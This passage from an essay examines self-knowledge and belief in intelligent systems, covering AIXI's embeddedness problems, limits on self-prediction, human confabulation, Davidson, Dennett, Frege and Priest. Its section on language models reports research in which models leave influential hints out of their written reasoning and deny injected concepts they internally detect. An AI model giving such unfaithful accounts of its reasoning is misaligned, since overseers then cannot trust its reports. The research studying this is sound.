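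Without a self-model, a damaged robot may need hundreds or thousands of physical trials to recover, but there is at least one other way to adapt quickly. "Robots that can adapt like animals" (Cully et al., 2015) describes a six-legged robot that recovered from damage in less than two minutes without identifying what was broken. A simulation of the undamaged robot had produced a list of about 13,000 gaits, with a predicted speed for each. The damaged robot tried promising gaits one at a time, lowered its predictions for similar gaits when one failed, and stopped when it found one that was good enough. It never had a correct model of its damaged body, but its list contained a great deal of information about how the undamaged body moved.

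### Judging one's own abilities

A system that can't judge its abilities will accept tasks it should refuse. Suppose the courier earns £1 for each parcel that arrives on time and pays £1 for each that is late. Half the parcels it is offered each have a 90 per cent chance of arriving on time, and the rest each have a 30 per cent chance. If it accepts them all, it earns an average of 20 pence per parcel offered. If it can tell the two kinds apart and declines the harder ones, that average rises to 40 pence.

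Some animals make similar decisions. In 2001 the psychologist Robert Hampton showed two rhesus monkeys a picture and later let them choose between a memory test, which could earn a favourite food, and a guaranteed but less attractive food. The monkeys scored better on tests they had chosen than on tests they could not refuse, so they apparently had some information about whether they remembered. This information may have been very limited, because a monkey could learn to decline the test whenever a memory signal was weak, without knowing anything else about its memory.

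People often misjudge their own abilities. In a 1981 study by Ola Svenson, 93 per cent of the American participants and 69 per cent of the Swedish ones considered themselves more skilful than the median driver in their group. Like errors about the world, such errors may not change decisions. If the courier estimated its chance of success with the harder orders at 45 per cent instead of 30, it would still decline them.

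### AIXI and the anvil

AIXI, the ideal agent that considers every computable world, cannot represent itself as part of any of them. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison of AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not believe that the game is running his brain. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) calls such an agent "dualistic". An embedded agent, by contrast, is smaller than its world and made of the same materials, so events in the world can change how it thinks.

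Critics of AIXI illustrate the difference with an anvil. Suppose a robot running an approximation of AIXI finds an anvil. It may learn that dropping the anvil on a camera makes the picture go dark, but it has no hypothesis in which the machine under the anvil calculates its choices. It might therefore drop the anvil on its own head to see what happens.

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, argues that unlimited evidence and computing power would not help AIXI, because the fault lies in the hypotheses it starts with. Hutter suggested that a person could watch AIXI and lower its reward as it began to lift the anvil. Bensinger objects that AIXI would still be certain that damage to its body could never corrupt its memories. A reader commented that his children would have been maimed long ago without supervision. Bensinger agreed that the important question is whether AIXI could ever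 learn better, as children do.

Another reader suggested that AIXI could learn from watching an anvil destroy an identical machine. But destroying one machine does not interrupt the other's observations, so the surviving machine only receives new input.

AIXI can, in a sense, represent its own death. The probabilities it gives to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1, because some of the programs it considers stop producing output. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of its chance of dying, meaning that it makes no more observations and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent like AIXI then behaves as if death were a permanent state with zero reward. If it knows its environment and its rewards are never negative, it avoids actions that would certainly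 kill it, but if its rewards are always negative, it prefers those actions.

The longer AIXI survives, the safer it believes its world is, whether or not that is true. Suppose it starts by giving equal probability to a safe world and to one with a 10 per cent risk of death at every step. If it is still running after 20 steps, the probability of the dangerous world has fallen to 11 per cent, so it estimates the risk at the next step at about 1 per cent, even if the real risk is 10 per cent. Martin and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches zero as AIXI keeps surviving, whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still expect that some untried actions would be fatal.

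Bensinger points out that a program that stops is a poor description of death, because it represents everything ending, when the world actually continues without the agent. An agent that understood death only this way could try to stay alive, but it would have no reason to arrange for anyone to finish its work. Self-protection alone may require less self-knowledge. People born unable to feel pain often injure themselves badly even though they know they have bodies, so human self-protection evidently depends on pain as well as self-knowledge.

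### Predicting one's own choices

An agent that makes long plans must predict what it will do later. The philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter gave the example of Professor Procrastinate in 1986. An editor asks him to review a book. The best outcome would be for him to accept and write the review, but if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and nobody will review the book in time. If he fails to predict this, he will accept and cause the worst outcome.

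Theorists have built self-prediction into universal agents. Self-AIXI, proposed in 2023, learns to predict its own behaviour and uses its predictions instead of planning far ahead. At each step it takes the action that would be best if it afterwards behaved as predicted. Under certain assumptions it eventually performs as well as AIXI, but one of its hypotheses must describe its actual policy. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a self-predicting agent that has consistent beliefs about its own policy. The construction relies on reflective oracles, the imaginary devices that Kim and Lee also used.

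Self-AIXI still keeps its beliefs about itself separate from its beliefs about the world. Wyeth and Hutter studied a more direct repair, "joint AIXI", which treats its actions and observations as the output of a single program. They tested it in about the simplest world possible, where each observation is a copy of the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never settles on this rule. However, an adversary has to choose these sequences, and no computer could generate them. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether joint AIXI's own choices would ever cause this failure. They also proved that rescaling its probabilities so they add up to 1 removes the failure in worlds without randomness.

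*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the same idea to worlds that contain other agents. The agent's hypotheses describe whole universes that include the agent itself, so what it learns about itself can change what it expects of others. Suppose two identical copies of such an agent choose separately whether to cooperate. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets nothing and the other gets 5.

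An agent that treats its choice as independent of its copy's will refuse to cooperate, because refusing earns more points whatever the copy does. Meulemans and colleagues' agent expects its copy to choose as it does, so it compares the 3 points it gets if both cooperate with the 1 point it gets if both refuse, and it cooperates. It predicts its copy's choice correctly from knowledge of itself. Some philosophers still consider cooperating for this reason irrational, because neither agent's choice causes the other's.

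An agent that is certain of its own choice runs into a different problem. To calculate what would happen if it took action A, it may divide the probability that it takes A and gets a given result by the probability that it takes A. If it knows that it won't take A, this is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant show that an agent that reasons by logical proof can make a stranger mistake. The agent can take either a $5 note or a $10 note. It searches for a proof that taking the $5 pays more, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

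1. Suppose P has a proof. The agent finds it and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, because the agent gets $5.
3. The second half is true as well. The agent does not take the $10, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. A proof of P would therefore make P true, and the agent can prove this.
5. According to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic from 1955, anyone who can prove that a proof of P would make P true can also prove P.
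6. The agent therefore finds a proof of P, if it searches for long enough, and takes the $5.

Meulemans and colleagues require their agent to give every possible action a probability above zero, to avoid dividing by zero. An agent that evaluates its options in this way must remain slightly uncertain about what it will do.

### Why complete self-knowledge is impossible

Demski and Garrabrant point out that an agent's complete model of itself would have to be as big as the whole agent, so it "can't fit inside its own head". A program can, however, contain a full copy of its own code, though it is hard for the program to work out what that code will do. If it runs a copy of itself to find out, that copy runs another copy, and so on without end.

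A second argument applies even to a system with unlimited speed and memory. Suppose the courier will reach a fork at noon and turn left or right. One of its components predicts which way it will turn and stores the prediction where the rest of the courier can read it. The courier's only rule is to read the prediction and do the opposite.

1. If the prediction is "left", the courier turns right, and the prediction is false.
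2. If the prediction is "right", the courier turns left, and the prediction is false.
3. If there is no prediction by noon, the component has failed to predict the choice.
4. The component therefore cannot predict the choice correctly, however much it knows.
5. A system with complete self-knowledge could consult a correct prediction of each of its choices. No system that consults its predictions and does the opposite can therefore have complete self-knowledge.

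Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar case, in which someone must map the route of an unfinished road while the builders look at the map and build the road somewhere else. In both cases the prediction fails because it affects the outcome it is about. An engineer who knew what the component would store could be right every time if she kept her own prediction to herself. If the courier followed its predictions, either prediction would be correct.

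Predicting a probability can help. Suppose that when the predicted probability of turning left is p, the courier turns left with probability 1 − p. A prediction of 50 per cent is then correct. Reflective oracles avoid contradiction in a similar way, by answering at random when a definite answer would be false. But a courier could still make every prediction wrong by always turning right if p is 50 per cent or more and left if it is less.

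Karl Popper argued more broadly in "Indeterminism in Quantum Physics and in Classical Physics" (1950) that even a deterministic calculating machine cannot fully predict its own future, whether or not it tries to defy its predictions. It would need a complete and current description of itself, but recording the description changes the machine and makes the description out of date. The narrator of Laurence Sterne's *Tristram Shandy* has the same problem, because he spends a year writing about the first day of his life.

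Thomas Breuer extended the limit from the future to the present. In "The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements" (1995), he proved that no observer can distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. For example, suppose a recorder made of 10 on-off switches is part of a machine with 12 switches in total. The machine has 4,096 possible states, but the recorder has only 1,024, so some of its readings must stand for several states of the machine. A larger recorder outside the machine could tell them all apart. Breuer's proof applies to both classical and quantum systems.

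Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, showed that the limits do not depend on the laws of physics. He gave a single mathematical description of devices that observe, predict or remember, then extended it to control. The only essential assumption is that the device is part of the universe it draws conclusions about. *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) explains that the basic results extend the liar paradox. For example, no device can correctly answer "Will your answer to this question be no?" with yes or no. Wolpert concluded that perfect prediction is impossible even in a universe without chaos or quantum randomness, and even for a device that can solve problems no computer can.

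These proofs rule out complete self-knowledge, so nothing could be intelligent if claim 3 required it. But the courier can still know its battery's range, the state of its wheels and what it will do at nearly every junction.

### How people explain their own choices

Human self-knowledge falls far short of these limits, especially when people explain their own reasoning. In "Telling More Than We Can Know" (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which 52 shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The share who chose each pair rose from left to right: 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent. When asked for their reasons, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have influenced them.

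In another experiment, participants memorised pairs of words. Those who had memorised "ocean" and "moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a brand of detergent. They explained that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mothers used it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to their higher mental processes. When they explain a choice, they rely on general ideas about what usually causes such choices, much as an outside observer would.

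Critics thought this conclusion was too strong. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that people can report what they are attending to, so their reports are more reliable when they think aloud than when they explain themselves afterwards. In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks questioned the stocking experiment. If shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and tended to prefer the most recent one, position affected their choice only by setting the order in which they compared the pairs. The shoppers might then have been right to deny that position itself had influenced them.

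Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues reported a more direct test in 2005. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After each choice they handed over the chosen photograph, but three times out of 15 they used a card trick to substitute the other one. Participants noticed only about 13 per cent of the swaps at the time. Including everyone who later claimed to have been suspicious raised the figure to no more than 26 per cent. Many participants then explained why they preferred a face they had rejected. One man said he liked earrings, although the woman he had actually chosen wore none.

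The experimenters called this effect choice blindness. It shows that people can sincerely explain a choice they did not make, but not that they never know their reasons. In 2013 Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment and had a trained interviewer help some participants recall in detail how they had made their choice. These participants detected 80 per cent of the swaps.

People who choose, plan and solve problems well often confabulate, which means they invent false explanations without intending to deceive. Intelligence therefore does not require an accurate account of one's own reasoning. Such an account would still be useful. For example, a shopper who knew she favoured whatever she looked at last could go back and check the other items.

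### Metzinger's transparent self-model

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argues in *Being No One* (2003) that the human self-model is misleading by its nature. He thinks people can't recognise it as a model, just as a person looking through a clean window sees the garden but not the glass. He calls this property transparency. People take the model's contents to be a real self that owns the body and does the thinking. In his view no such self exists, and there is only an organism and the model its brain produces.

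The rubber hand illusion shows how easily this model can change. In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen hid each participant's hand behind a screen, placed a rubber hand in view and stroked both hands with paintbrushes at the same time. Many participants came to feel that the rubber hand was their own. Their sense of owning a hand therefore depended on a model that could include the wrong object. But this mistake occurs in unusual conditions, and the model normally puts people's limbs in the right places.

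The philosopher Dan Zahavi replied in 2005 to Metzinger's claim about what a self is. He argued that Metzinger had refuted only the idea of a self as a separate, unchanging object, and that many philosophers mean something more modest by the word. If Metzinger is right, humans are intelligent beings whose self-models are accurate about many practical matters but wrong about what humans are.

Metzinger also uses his theory to explain consciousness, but a self-model as defined here is only information. Bongard's robot modelled its own legs, and few people would suppose it felt anything. The aliens in Peter Watts's novel *Blindsight* (2006) are far cleverer than humans and are not conscious, but they would still need information about their own bodies to move around.

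### How language models describe their own workings

Language models can explain their answers fluently, and researchers can compare some of these explanations with what happened inside the network. "On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, traced how the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the approximate size of the total, while another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the total must end in 5. Together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

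The model gave the correct answer and described a correct method, but it had not used that method. The researchers suggested that it had learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had separately developed its own way of adding during training. Nisbett and Wilson's participants did something similar when they explained their choices with general ideas about why people choose things.

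Models that write out their reasoning before answering do not always disclose what influenced their answers. In another Anthropic study from 2025, "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think", Yanda Chen and colleagues added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 did so 39 per cent of the time.

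These results leave open some kinds of access to internal states. Anthropic tested for such access with a method called concept injection, first reported in October 2025 and described in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). The researchers recorded the pattern of internal activity that a word such as "bread" produces. They then added this pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation and asked the model whether it noticed an injected thought.

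With the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It reported no injected thoughts in 100 trials without an injection. It often identified the concept before it had written anything related to it, so in those cases it could not have inferred the answer from its own text.

Another experiment resembled choice blindness. The researchers put an out-of-place word into the model's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. It usually answered that the word was an accident. But if they had also injected the matching concept into its earlier internal activity, it was more likely to say it had meant the word and to invent a reason for it. Its answer therefore depended partly on a record of its earlier internal state, and the researchers could falsify that record. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language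 Models* describes the models' introspective ability as limited and notes that such injections never occur in normal use.

Later tests kept the basic design. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tells the model that half the trials will contain an injected thought. It scores noticing an injection separately from naming the right concept, because a model that often says yes will detect many injections by luck.

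A model may also have information about itself that it doesn't report. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. When asked about the injections, the model almost always denied them, reporting only 0.3 per cent. But its middle layers contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the final layers.

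The researchers then gave the model a document arguing that AI systems can introspect. The detection rate rose to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If the document had only made the model more likely to say yes, false alarms would have risen substantially too. The model could also partly identify which of nine concepts had been injected. Its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without the document. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would carry 3.17 bits. The model's original denials were therefore poor evidence of what it could detect.

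## Whether a mind could have mostly false beliefs or a different logic

The shoppers who gave the wrong reasons for choosing a pair of stockings still knew that they were in a shop, looking at stockings and answering a question. Their mistake was one false belief among many true ones. If claim 2 requires mostly true beliefs, a capable mind that was wrong about nearly everything would refute it. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that no such mind is possible, because a creature's states wouldn't count as beliefs if most of them were false.

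### Davidson's argument against massive error

In "Radical Interpretation" (1973), Davidson considered how an interpreter could understand a speaker without already knowing her language or beliefs. Suppose she says the same unfamiliar word whenever a rabbit runs past. To find out what the word means, the interpreter has to know what she thinks she is seeing, but to find out what she thinks, he has to know what her words mean. He can get started only by assuming that she is right about what is in front of her.

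Under the principle of charity, an interpreter must find most of a creature's beliefs true and reasonable in order to interpret it as having beliefs at all. Pritchard (2013), in *Davidson and Radical Skepticism*, explains that the principle has two parts: the interpreter looks for beliefs that are broadly consistent with each other, and for beliefs that are correct about the things around the speaker. The interpreter may later give up any single guess about what the speaker believes.

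In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), Davidson turned this advice about method into a claim about all minds. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief gets its content from whatever regularly causes it and from its links to other beliefs.
2. If a creature has beliefs, an interpreter who started from nothing could in principle discover what they are.
3. Such an interpreter has to assume that most of them are true, and to take the simplest ones to be about the things that cause them.
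4. Because of premise 1, the simplest beliefs really are about the things that cause them, so the interpreter's assumption is correct.
5. Most of the creature's beliefs are therefore true.

*Davidson and coherence* (2012) quotes a passage in which Davidson infers that we may presume a person's belief is true if it fits with most of their other beliefs. He did not claim that mostly true beliefs amount to knowledge, since people can hold true beliefs for bad reasons.

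### Objections to the premises

A rabbit causes the speaker's word, but so do the light it reflects and the pattern on her retina, so premise 1 does not explain why the word is about the rabbit. Davidson answered that settling this takes two creatures. Each reacts to the rabbit and to the other's reaction, and the rabbit is where their lines of sight cross. He called this triangulation and thought that nothing could have thoughts without it. On this view, a machine that had never communicated with anyone would have no thoughts, however much it could do. In 1987 he similarly accepted that "Swampman", an imaginary exact copy of himself created by accident by lightning, would mean nothing by its words because it has no history of dealing with people or things. Many philosophers accept that causes help to determine content, but far fewer accept that a solitary creature cannot think.

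Premise 1 also changes what counts as a false belief. Sceptics imagine a brain that scientists keep alive in a vat and connect to a computer, which gives it experiences of an ordinary life. The brain seems to have mostly false beliefs, because it thinks it is walking among trees. But if causes determine content, its "tree" thoughts are about the computer states that produce them, and most of those thoughts may be true. Pritchard cites the philosopher Michael Williams's objection that the brain would still be deeply mistaken about its situation, because it would not take its thoughts to be about a computer.

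This makes Davidson's conclusion weaker support for claim 2 than it first appears. If Hoffman is right that a tomato is only an icon for something quite different, and that thing regularly causes people to believe that a tomato is in front of them, then on Davidson's account their belief is about that thing and is usually true. His argument rules out mostly false beliefs, but it allows the things people's beliefs are about to be very different from what they suppose.

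Premise 2 rules out minds that nobody could interpret. *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* argues that Davidson's conclusion depends on a prior view that minds can be interpreted. Davidson also argued that the idea of a wholly untranslatable language makes no sense. That would support the premise, but someone curious about very unfamiliar minds has no reason to grant the premise at the start.

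The philosopher Richard Grandy challenged premise 3 in 1973. In his example, a man arrives at a party, sees another man drinking from a martini glass and says, "The man with the martini is a philosopher." The glass contains water, and the man holding it is not a philosopher. In the garden, where the speaker can't see him, a philosopher is drinking the only real martini at the party. An interpreter who tried only to maximise the speaker's true beliefs would take the remark to be about the man in the garden. Grandy proposed instead that an interpreter should attribute the beliefs that make a person's behaviour easiest to understand, including mistakes that anyone in that position would make.

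Grandy's rule allows more error than Davidson's, but the speaker can make his mistake only if he is right that he is at a party and that a man is holding a glass. The rule also suits the network whose routes implied an impossible map of Manhattan, because its behaviour is easier to understand if we assume it had a mostly correct map and sometimes lost track of its position.

Step 4 is the most disputed, since an interpreter and a speaker might understand each other perfectly because they share false beliefs. Davidson replied in 1983 by imagining an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what causes people to say what they say. Using the usual method, this interpreter would find that most of a speaker's beliefs agreed with his own. Since all his beliefs are true, most of the speaker's would be too.

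Pritchard describes three objections to Davidson's omniscient interpreter. An omniscient being would already know what caused each remark, so it would not need to interpret charitably. It might also take the beliefs of a brain in a vat to be about the computer and so find them mostly true, but the brain's basic misunderstanding would remain. Kirk Ludwig pointed out that one could just as easily imagine an interpreter who is wrong about nearly everything. If this interpreter must also find that most of a speaker's beliefs agree with his own, then most of the speaker's beliefs are false. Avoiding this conclusion requires a separate reason to think such an interpreter is impossible, and anyone who had that reason wouldn't need the omniscient interpreter. By 1999 Davidson regretted having introduced the omniscient interpreter.

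Without the omniscient interpreter, step 4 depends entirely on the account of content in premise 1. A. C. Genova objected that the argument then shows only that people must think of their beliefs as mostly true, not that the beliefs are mostly true. Barry Stroud had raised the same objection in 1968 to arguments of this kind, which start from what thinking requires. Bueno likewise argues in *Davidson and Skepticism* that Davidson's premises do not weaken scepticism. Pritchard replies that Davidson later made the weaker claim that the sceptic's question never arises if Davidson's account of thought is correct. But the account won't persuade someone who already finds massive error conceivable.

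Genova's objection matters most to a person who worries about her own beliefs. It matters less to an investigator who wants to know whether an unfamiliar machine has beliefs, because she is looking for a rule about when to attribute them. But she could not learn from such a rule what the machine can do. Davidson's posthumous collection *Problems of Rationality* (2004) distinguishes thought from the many abilities that let creatures get around and tell things apart. He held that thought requires the concept of error, the idea that one might be mistaken, and that only creatures that communicate can have this concept.

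Davidson made a similar distinction about machines. Passing the Turing test would show that a computer could put sentences together correctly, but not that it meant anything by them. To know that, a judge would have to see which things in a shared world cause its answers. Davidson would therefore say that a capable system without a roughly true picture of the world has skills but no thoughts, rather than that it is highly intelligent but mistaken. Such a system would be unintelligent in Block's sense, which requires thought, but might still score very well on Legg and Hutter's measure.

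### Dennett's test for having beliefs

Davidson's interpreter tries to understand speech, whereas Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, starts from prediction, so his account also covers creatures that don't speak. He distinguishes three ways to predict what something will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material make-up and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one assumes that it will work as its maker intended. This is how most people predict that an alarm clock will ring at seven without knowing whether it contains springs or chips.

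Taking the intentional stance toward something means treating it as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. Dennett holds that if this method predicts a thing's behaviour reliably and in detail, that is all it takes for the thing to really have beliefs.

On this account too, believers mainly believe truths. Dennett's rule is to attribute to a creature every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. A false belief needs a special explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a drinker who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool correctly believes that he is in a bar, that the stool is a yard away and that he seems to see a snake.

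Dennett considers the Greek philosopher Democritus, whose physics we may suppose was entirely false. Democritus still knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals, and he had millions of passing beliefs about what he saw, so his theories were a tiny fraction of his beliefs. Having mostly true beliefs is therefore a weak condition, since a mind could meet it while being wrong about everything that scientists and philosophers care about. Dennett also doubts that anyone could devise an agreed method of counting beliefs.

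A thing does not have beliefs just because someone can describe it as having them. Dennett jokes that the lectern in his lecture room might believe it is at the centre of the civilised world and want to stay there. We could predict from this that the lectern won't move, but we already knew that. Thermostats are slightly better candidates for having beliefs, but an observer can attribute as-if beliefs to them in many ways. The same device could control the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing in the device itself makes its states about heat.

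Dennett imagines giving a thermostat an eye that recognises shivering people, some knowledge of geography and the ability to buy fuel from the cheapest dealer. Each addition reduces the number of interpretations that fit the system, until in practice only one does. People then say that the system contains a representation of its surroundings. Dennett sees no single step at which the thermostat suddenly becomes a believer.

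The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined Martians with vastly superior intelligence who could predict everything people do from the motions of particles, much as engineers understand a thermostat. He suggested that humans might then not be believers from the Martians' point of view. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a real pattern. They could predict the exact movements of a stockbroker's fingers and vocal cords as he orders 500 shares of General Motors, but they would not notice that countless other movements would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

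The pattern also makes prediction much easier. Suppose a woman answers the telephone and tells her husband to pick up wine before he brings his boss home to dinner. Anyone who hears her can predict that a car with two people in it will arrive within the hour and that one of them will be carrying a bottle. To predict the same thing, the Martian has to calculate every turn and near-collision on the way.

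So a system can be a believer even if someone can predict it from its mechanism. It fails Dennett's test only if treating it as rational gives no useful predictions. Watt's governor comes close to failing, because an engineer who knows its design gains almost nothing by treating it as having goals. A system that succeeded at many different goals could hardly fail the test. Someone playing a strong chess program can't predict its next move, but knowing its goal and that it plays well is enough for her to predict that she will lose. An agent that achieved nearly any goal people gave it would be predictable in the same way, even if every step baffled them.

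Dennett would therefore count such an agent as a believer. By his rule for attributing beliefs, most of its beliefs would also be true, but an observer would again be inferring this accuracy from the agent's success. In the remaining case, where a system has goals that no human could recognise as goals, people might miss the pattern, as the Martians did.

Dennett also mentions "marvelous, nifty, invulnerable entities" that never observe, predict or communicate. He doesn't deny that they could exist, but he can't see what would lead anyone to call them intelligent, however long they last. A being's survival is no more an achievement than a mountain's if nothing threatens it and it never needs to find anything out.

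Block's conversation machine is a harder case for Dennett because it passes his test. Anyone could predict its replies by treating it as a sensible person. His account doesn't rule it out in principle, but he argues that no such machine could actually exist. Adding ten per cent more inputs or words to a system can multiply its internal complexity many times, so a brain of limited size must have some compact way of representing the world. He thinks a language-like code is the most promising idea, mainly because nobody has described an alternative in detail, but he warns that it could be wrong.

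The intentional stance also has limits with ordinary believers. Dennett pointed out in an earlier essay, *Intentional Systems*, that one can predict a malfunction only from the physical stance. In *True Believers* he compares a confused person to a partly melted amplifier, for which no wiring diagram is correct any more. If a man's actions fit two incompatible beliefs equally well, there may be no fact about which one he holds. A mind made of local rules that don't fit together could often be in this condition, with definite beliefs only where its rules agreed.

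### Frege's unknown type of madness

Davidson and Dennett both assume that a believer is at least roughly logical. The German logician Gottlob Frege considered beings that are not. In the foreword to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), he argued against logicians who held that the laws of logic describe how human beings happen to think. He considered what they would say about beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours and led them to opposite conclusions even in practical matters. His opponents would have to say that one set of laws holds for those beings and another for us. Frege said he would call the beings' way of thinking "a hitherto unknown type of madness".

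Frege held that the laws of logic are laws of truth, and that everyone ought to follow them whether or not anyone does. He thought we can imagine beings who reject a law such as "every object is identical with itself", but we can't imagine them being right. On this view, a mind could have a different logic, but it would be mistaken, and its mistakes would sooner or later affect what it does.

*What could be the Great Debt to Frege* (Shieh, 2021) discusses a difficulty with this idea raised by Thomas Ricketts, who named these beings "logical aliens". Frege treated logic as a science that discovers truths. In other sciences, one can suppose that a law is false and work out the consequences. For instance, if gravity weakened more quickly with distance, planets would follow different orbits. But working out consequences requires logic, so nobody can suppose a basic law of logic to be false and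 see what follows. It is therefore unclear what Frege's explorers are supposed to have found.

The philosopher James Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, developed the problem further. One can put it as a dilemma about the word "contradict":

1. If the aliens' laws contradict ours, they deny something that we affirm.
2. Denying what someone else affirms means treating the two claims as incompatible, and this is itself part of our logic.
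3. So if the aliens disagree with us, they share that part of our logic.
4. If they don't share it, they don't disagree with us, and we have no reason to call what they do thinking.

Either way, nobody has yet described a thinker whose logic is wholly opposed to ours. The dilemma doesn't apply to beings who share most of our logic and reject a single law. Strandberg (2021) explains in *The Logical Alien* that Conant thinks the question "Could there be a logical alien?" should be answered neither yes nor no, because those who ask it have not made clear what they are asking. Likewise, we can't decide whether such a being would be intelligent until somebody describes what it does.

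### People who sell wood by area

In his *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, which he wrote between 1937 and 1944, Ludwig Wittgenstein complained that Frege never said what the madness would actually be like. He offered his own examples. In one, people stack wood in piles of different heights and charge for the area of ground each pile covers. They justify this by saying that anyone who buys more wood must of course pay more.

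Suppose wood costs £10 per square metre of ground covered. Two cubic metres of wood in a pile two metres high cover one square metre and cost £10. If the same wood is piled half a metre high, it covers four square metres and costs £40. Wittgenstein imagined trying to correct people who price wood this way by spreading out a small pile in front of them. They might see their mistake, but they might also say that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. In that case, he thought, we would have to conclude that they don't mean what we do by "a lot of wood" and that they have a different system of payment.

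This interpretation applies the principle of charity by treating a startling error as a difference in meaning, so the wood sellers no longer seem to have a strange logic. But it also has to fit everything else they do, and Stroud argued in "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965) that the example fails at this point. It seems intelligible only because Wittgenstein describes so little of these people's lives. If they think a plank becomes more wood when it is laid flat, what do they think happens to its weight? A man could lift the most wood he can carry, drop it, and conclude from the area it covers that he had lifted more than he can carry. A buyer could also pay £10 for each tall pile, spread it out and sell it for £40.

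Stroud thought it a contingent fact that people find the same steps natural when they count and measure, and that people with a different nature might have counted and measured differently. But we understand such an alternative less and less as we try to describe it in full. According to *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, a review of a collection of essays on Conant's paper, Stroud also doubts both Conant's reading of Frege and the idea that necessary truths are the kind of thing one can explain.

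On Stroud's view, we might have good evidence that the wood sellers were intelligent without understanding how they reasoned about wood. For example, they might build sound houses, keep warm in winter and never lose money to the clever buyer. This would suggest that they somehow keep track of the real quantity of wood, whatever they say when they set a price. If they lost money to every visitor, Frege's verdict would be more attractive.

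### A philosopher who accepts some contradictions

The British philosopher Graham Priest is a real example of a thinker who rejects a basic law of logic. Since his book *In Contradiction* (1987), he has argued that a few contradictions are true. His main example is the liar sentence, "This sentence is false." If it is true, it is false, and if it is false, it is true. Most logicians look for a rule that prevents this problem, but Priest accepts that the sentence is both true and false. He also thinks that inconsistent laws can make someone both legally obliged and not legally obliged to do the same thing.

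In standard logic, a single contradiction would be a disaster, because anything at all follows from it:

1. The bridge is open, and the bridge is not open.
2. So the bridge is open.
3. So either the bridge is open or the moon is made of cheese.
4. But the bridge is not open, according to line 1.
5. So the moon is made of cheese.

The last step is invalid in Priest's logic, which allows a sentence to be true, false or both. An inference is valid in this logic only if it never leads from premises that are all true, even if some are also false, to a conclusion that is only false. If "The bridge is open" is both true and false, line 3 is true because its first half is, and line 4 is also true. But the conclusion about the moon is only false, so the inference is not valid.

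A logic like this has practical uses even if no contradiction is true. If one of the robot courier's sensors reports that the bridge is open and another reports that it is shut, the courier needs to continue its deliveries without inferring unrelated claims from the conflict, such as that its battery is empty.

Davidson's view seems to rule out beliefs like Priest's. Jackman quotes Davidson's claim that nothing a person said or did could justify attributing to him a "straightforwardly and obviously contradictory belief". Davidson tried to explain ordinary inconsistency by suggesting that a mind can contain partly independent groups of beliefs, so a person can believe something in one group and its opposite in another without ever putting the two together. This explanation doesn't seem to cover Priest, who puts them together in print and gives reasons for doing so.

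A defender of Davidson could reply that Priest means something unusual by "not", just as the wood sellers mean something unusual by "a lot". Priest answers that he uses the ordinary word and that standard logic gives a poor account of it. Whoever is right, Priest's case shows that someone can accept a contradiction without being unintelligible or unintelligent. His opponents can follow his proofs, point out mistakes in them and predict what he will say next. He accepts most of what they accept and uses ordinary reasoning unless he has reason to suspect a contradiction.

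A mind that accepted every contradiction would rule out no possibilities, so it could not choose one action over another. Aristotle asked why a person who claims to accept them all doesn't walk over a cliff, and answered that he evidently does not think falling is equally good and not good. Priest agrees that accepting everything would be irrational.

### Judging reasoning by its results

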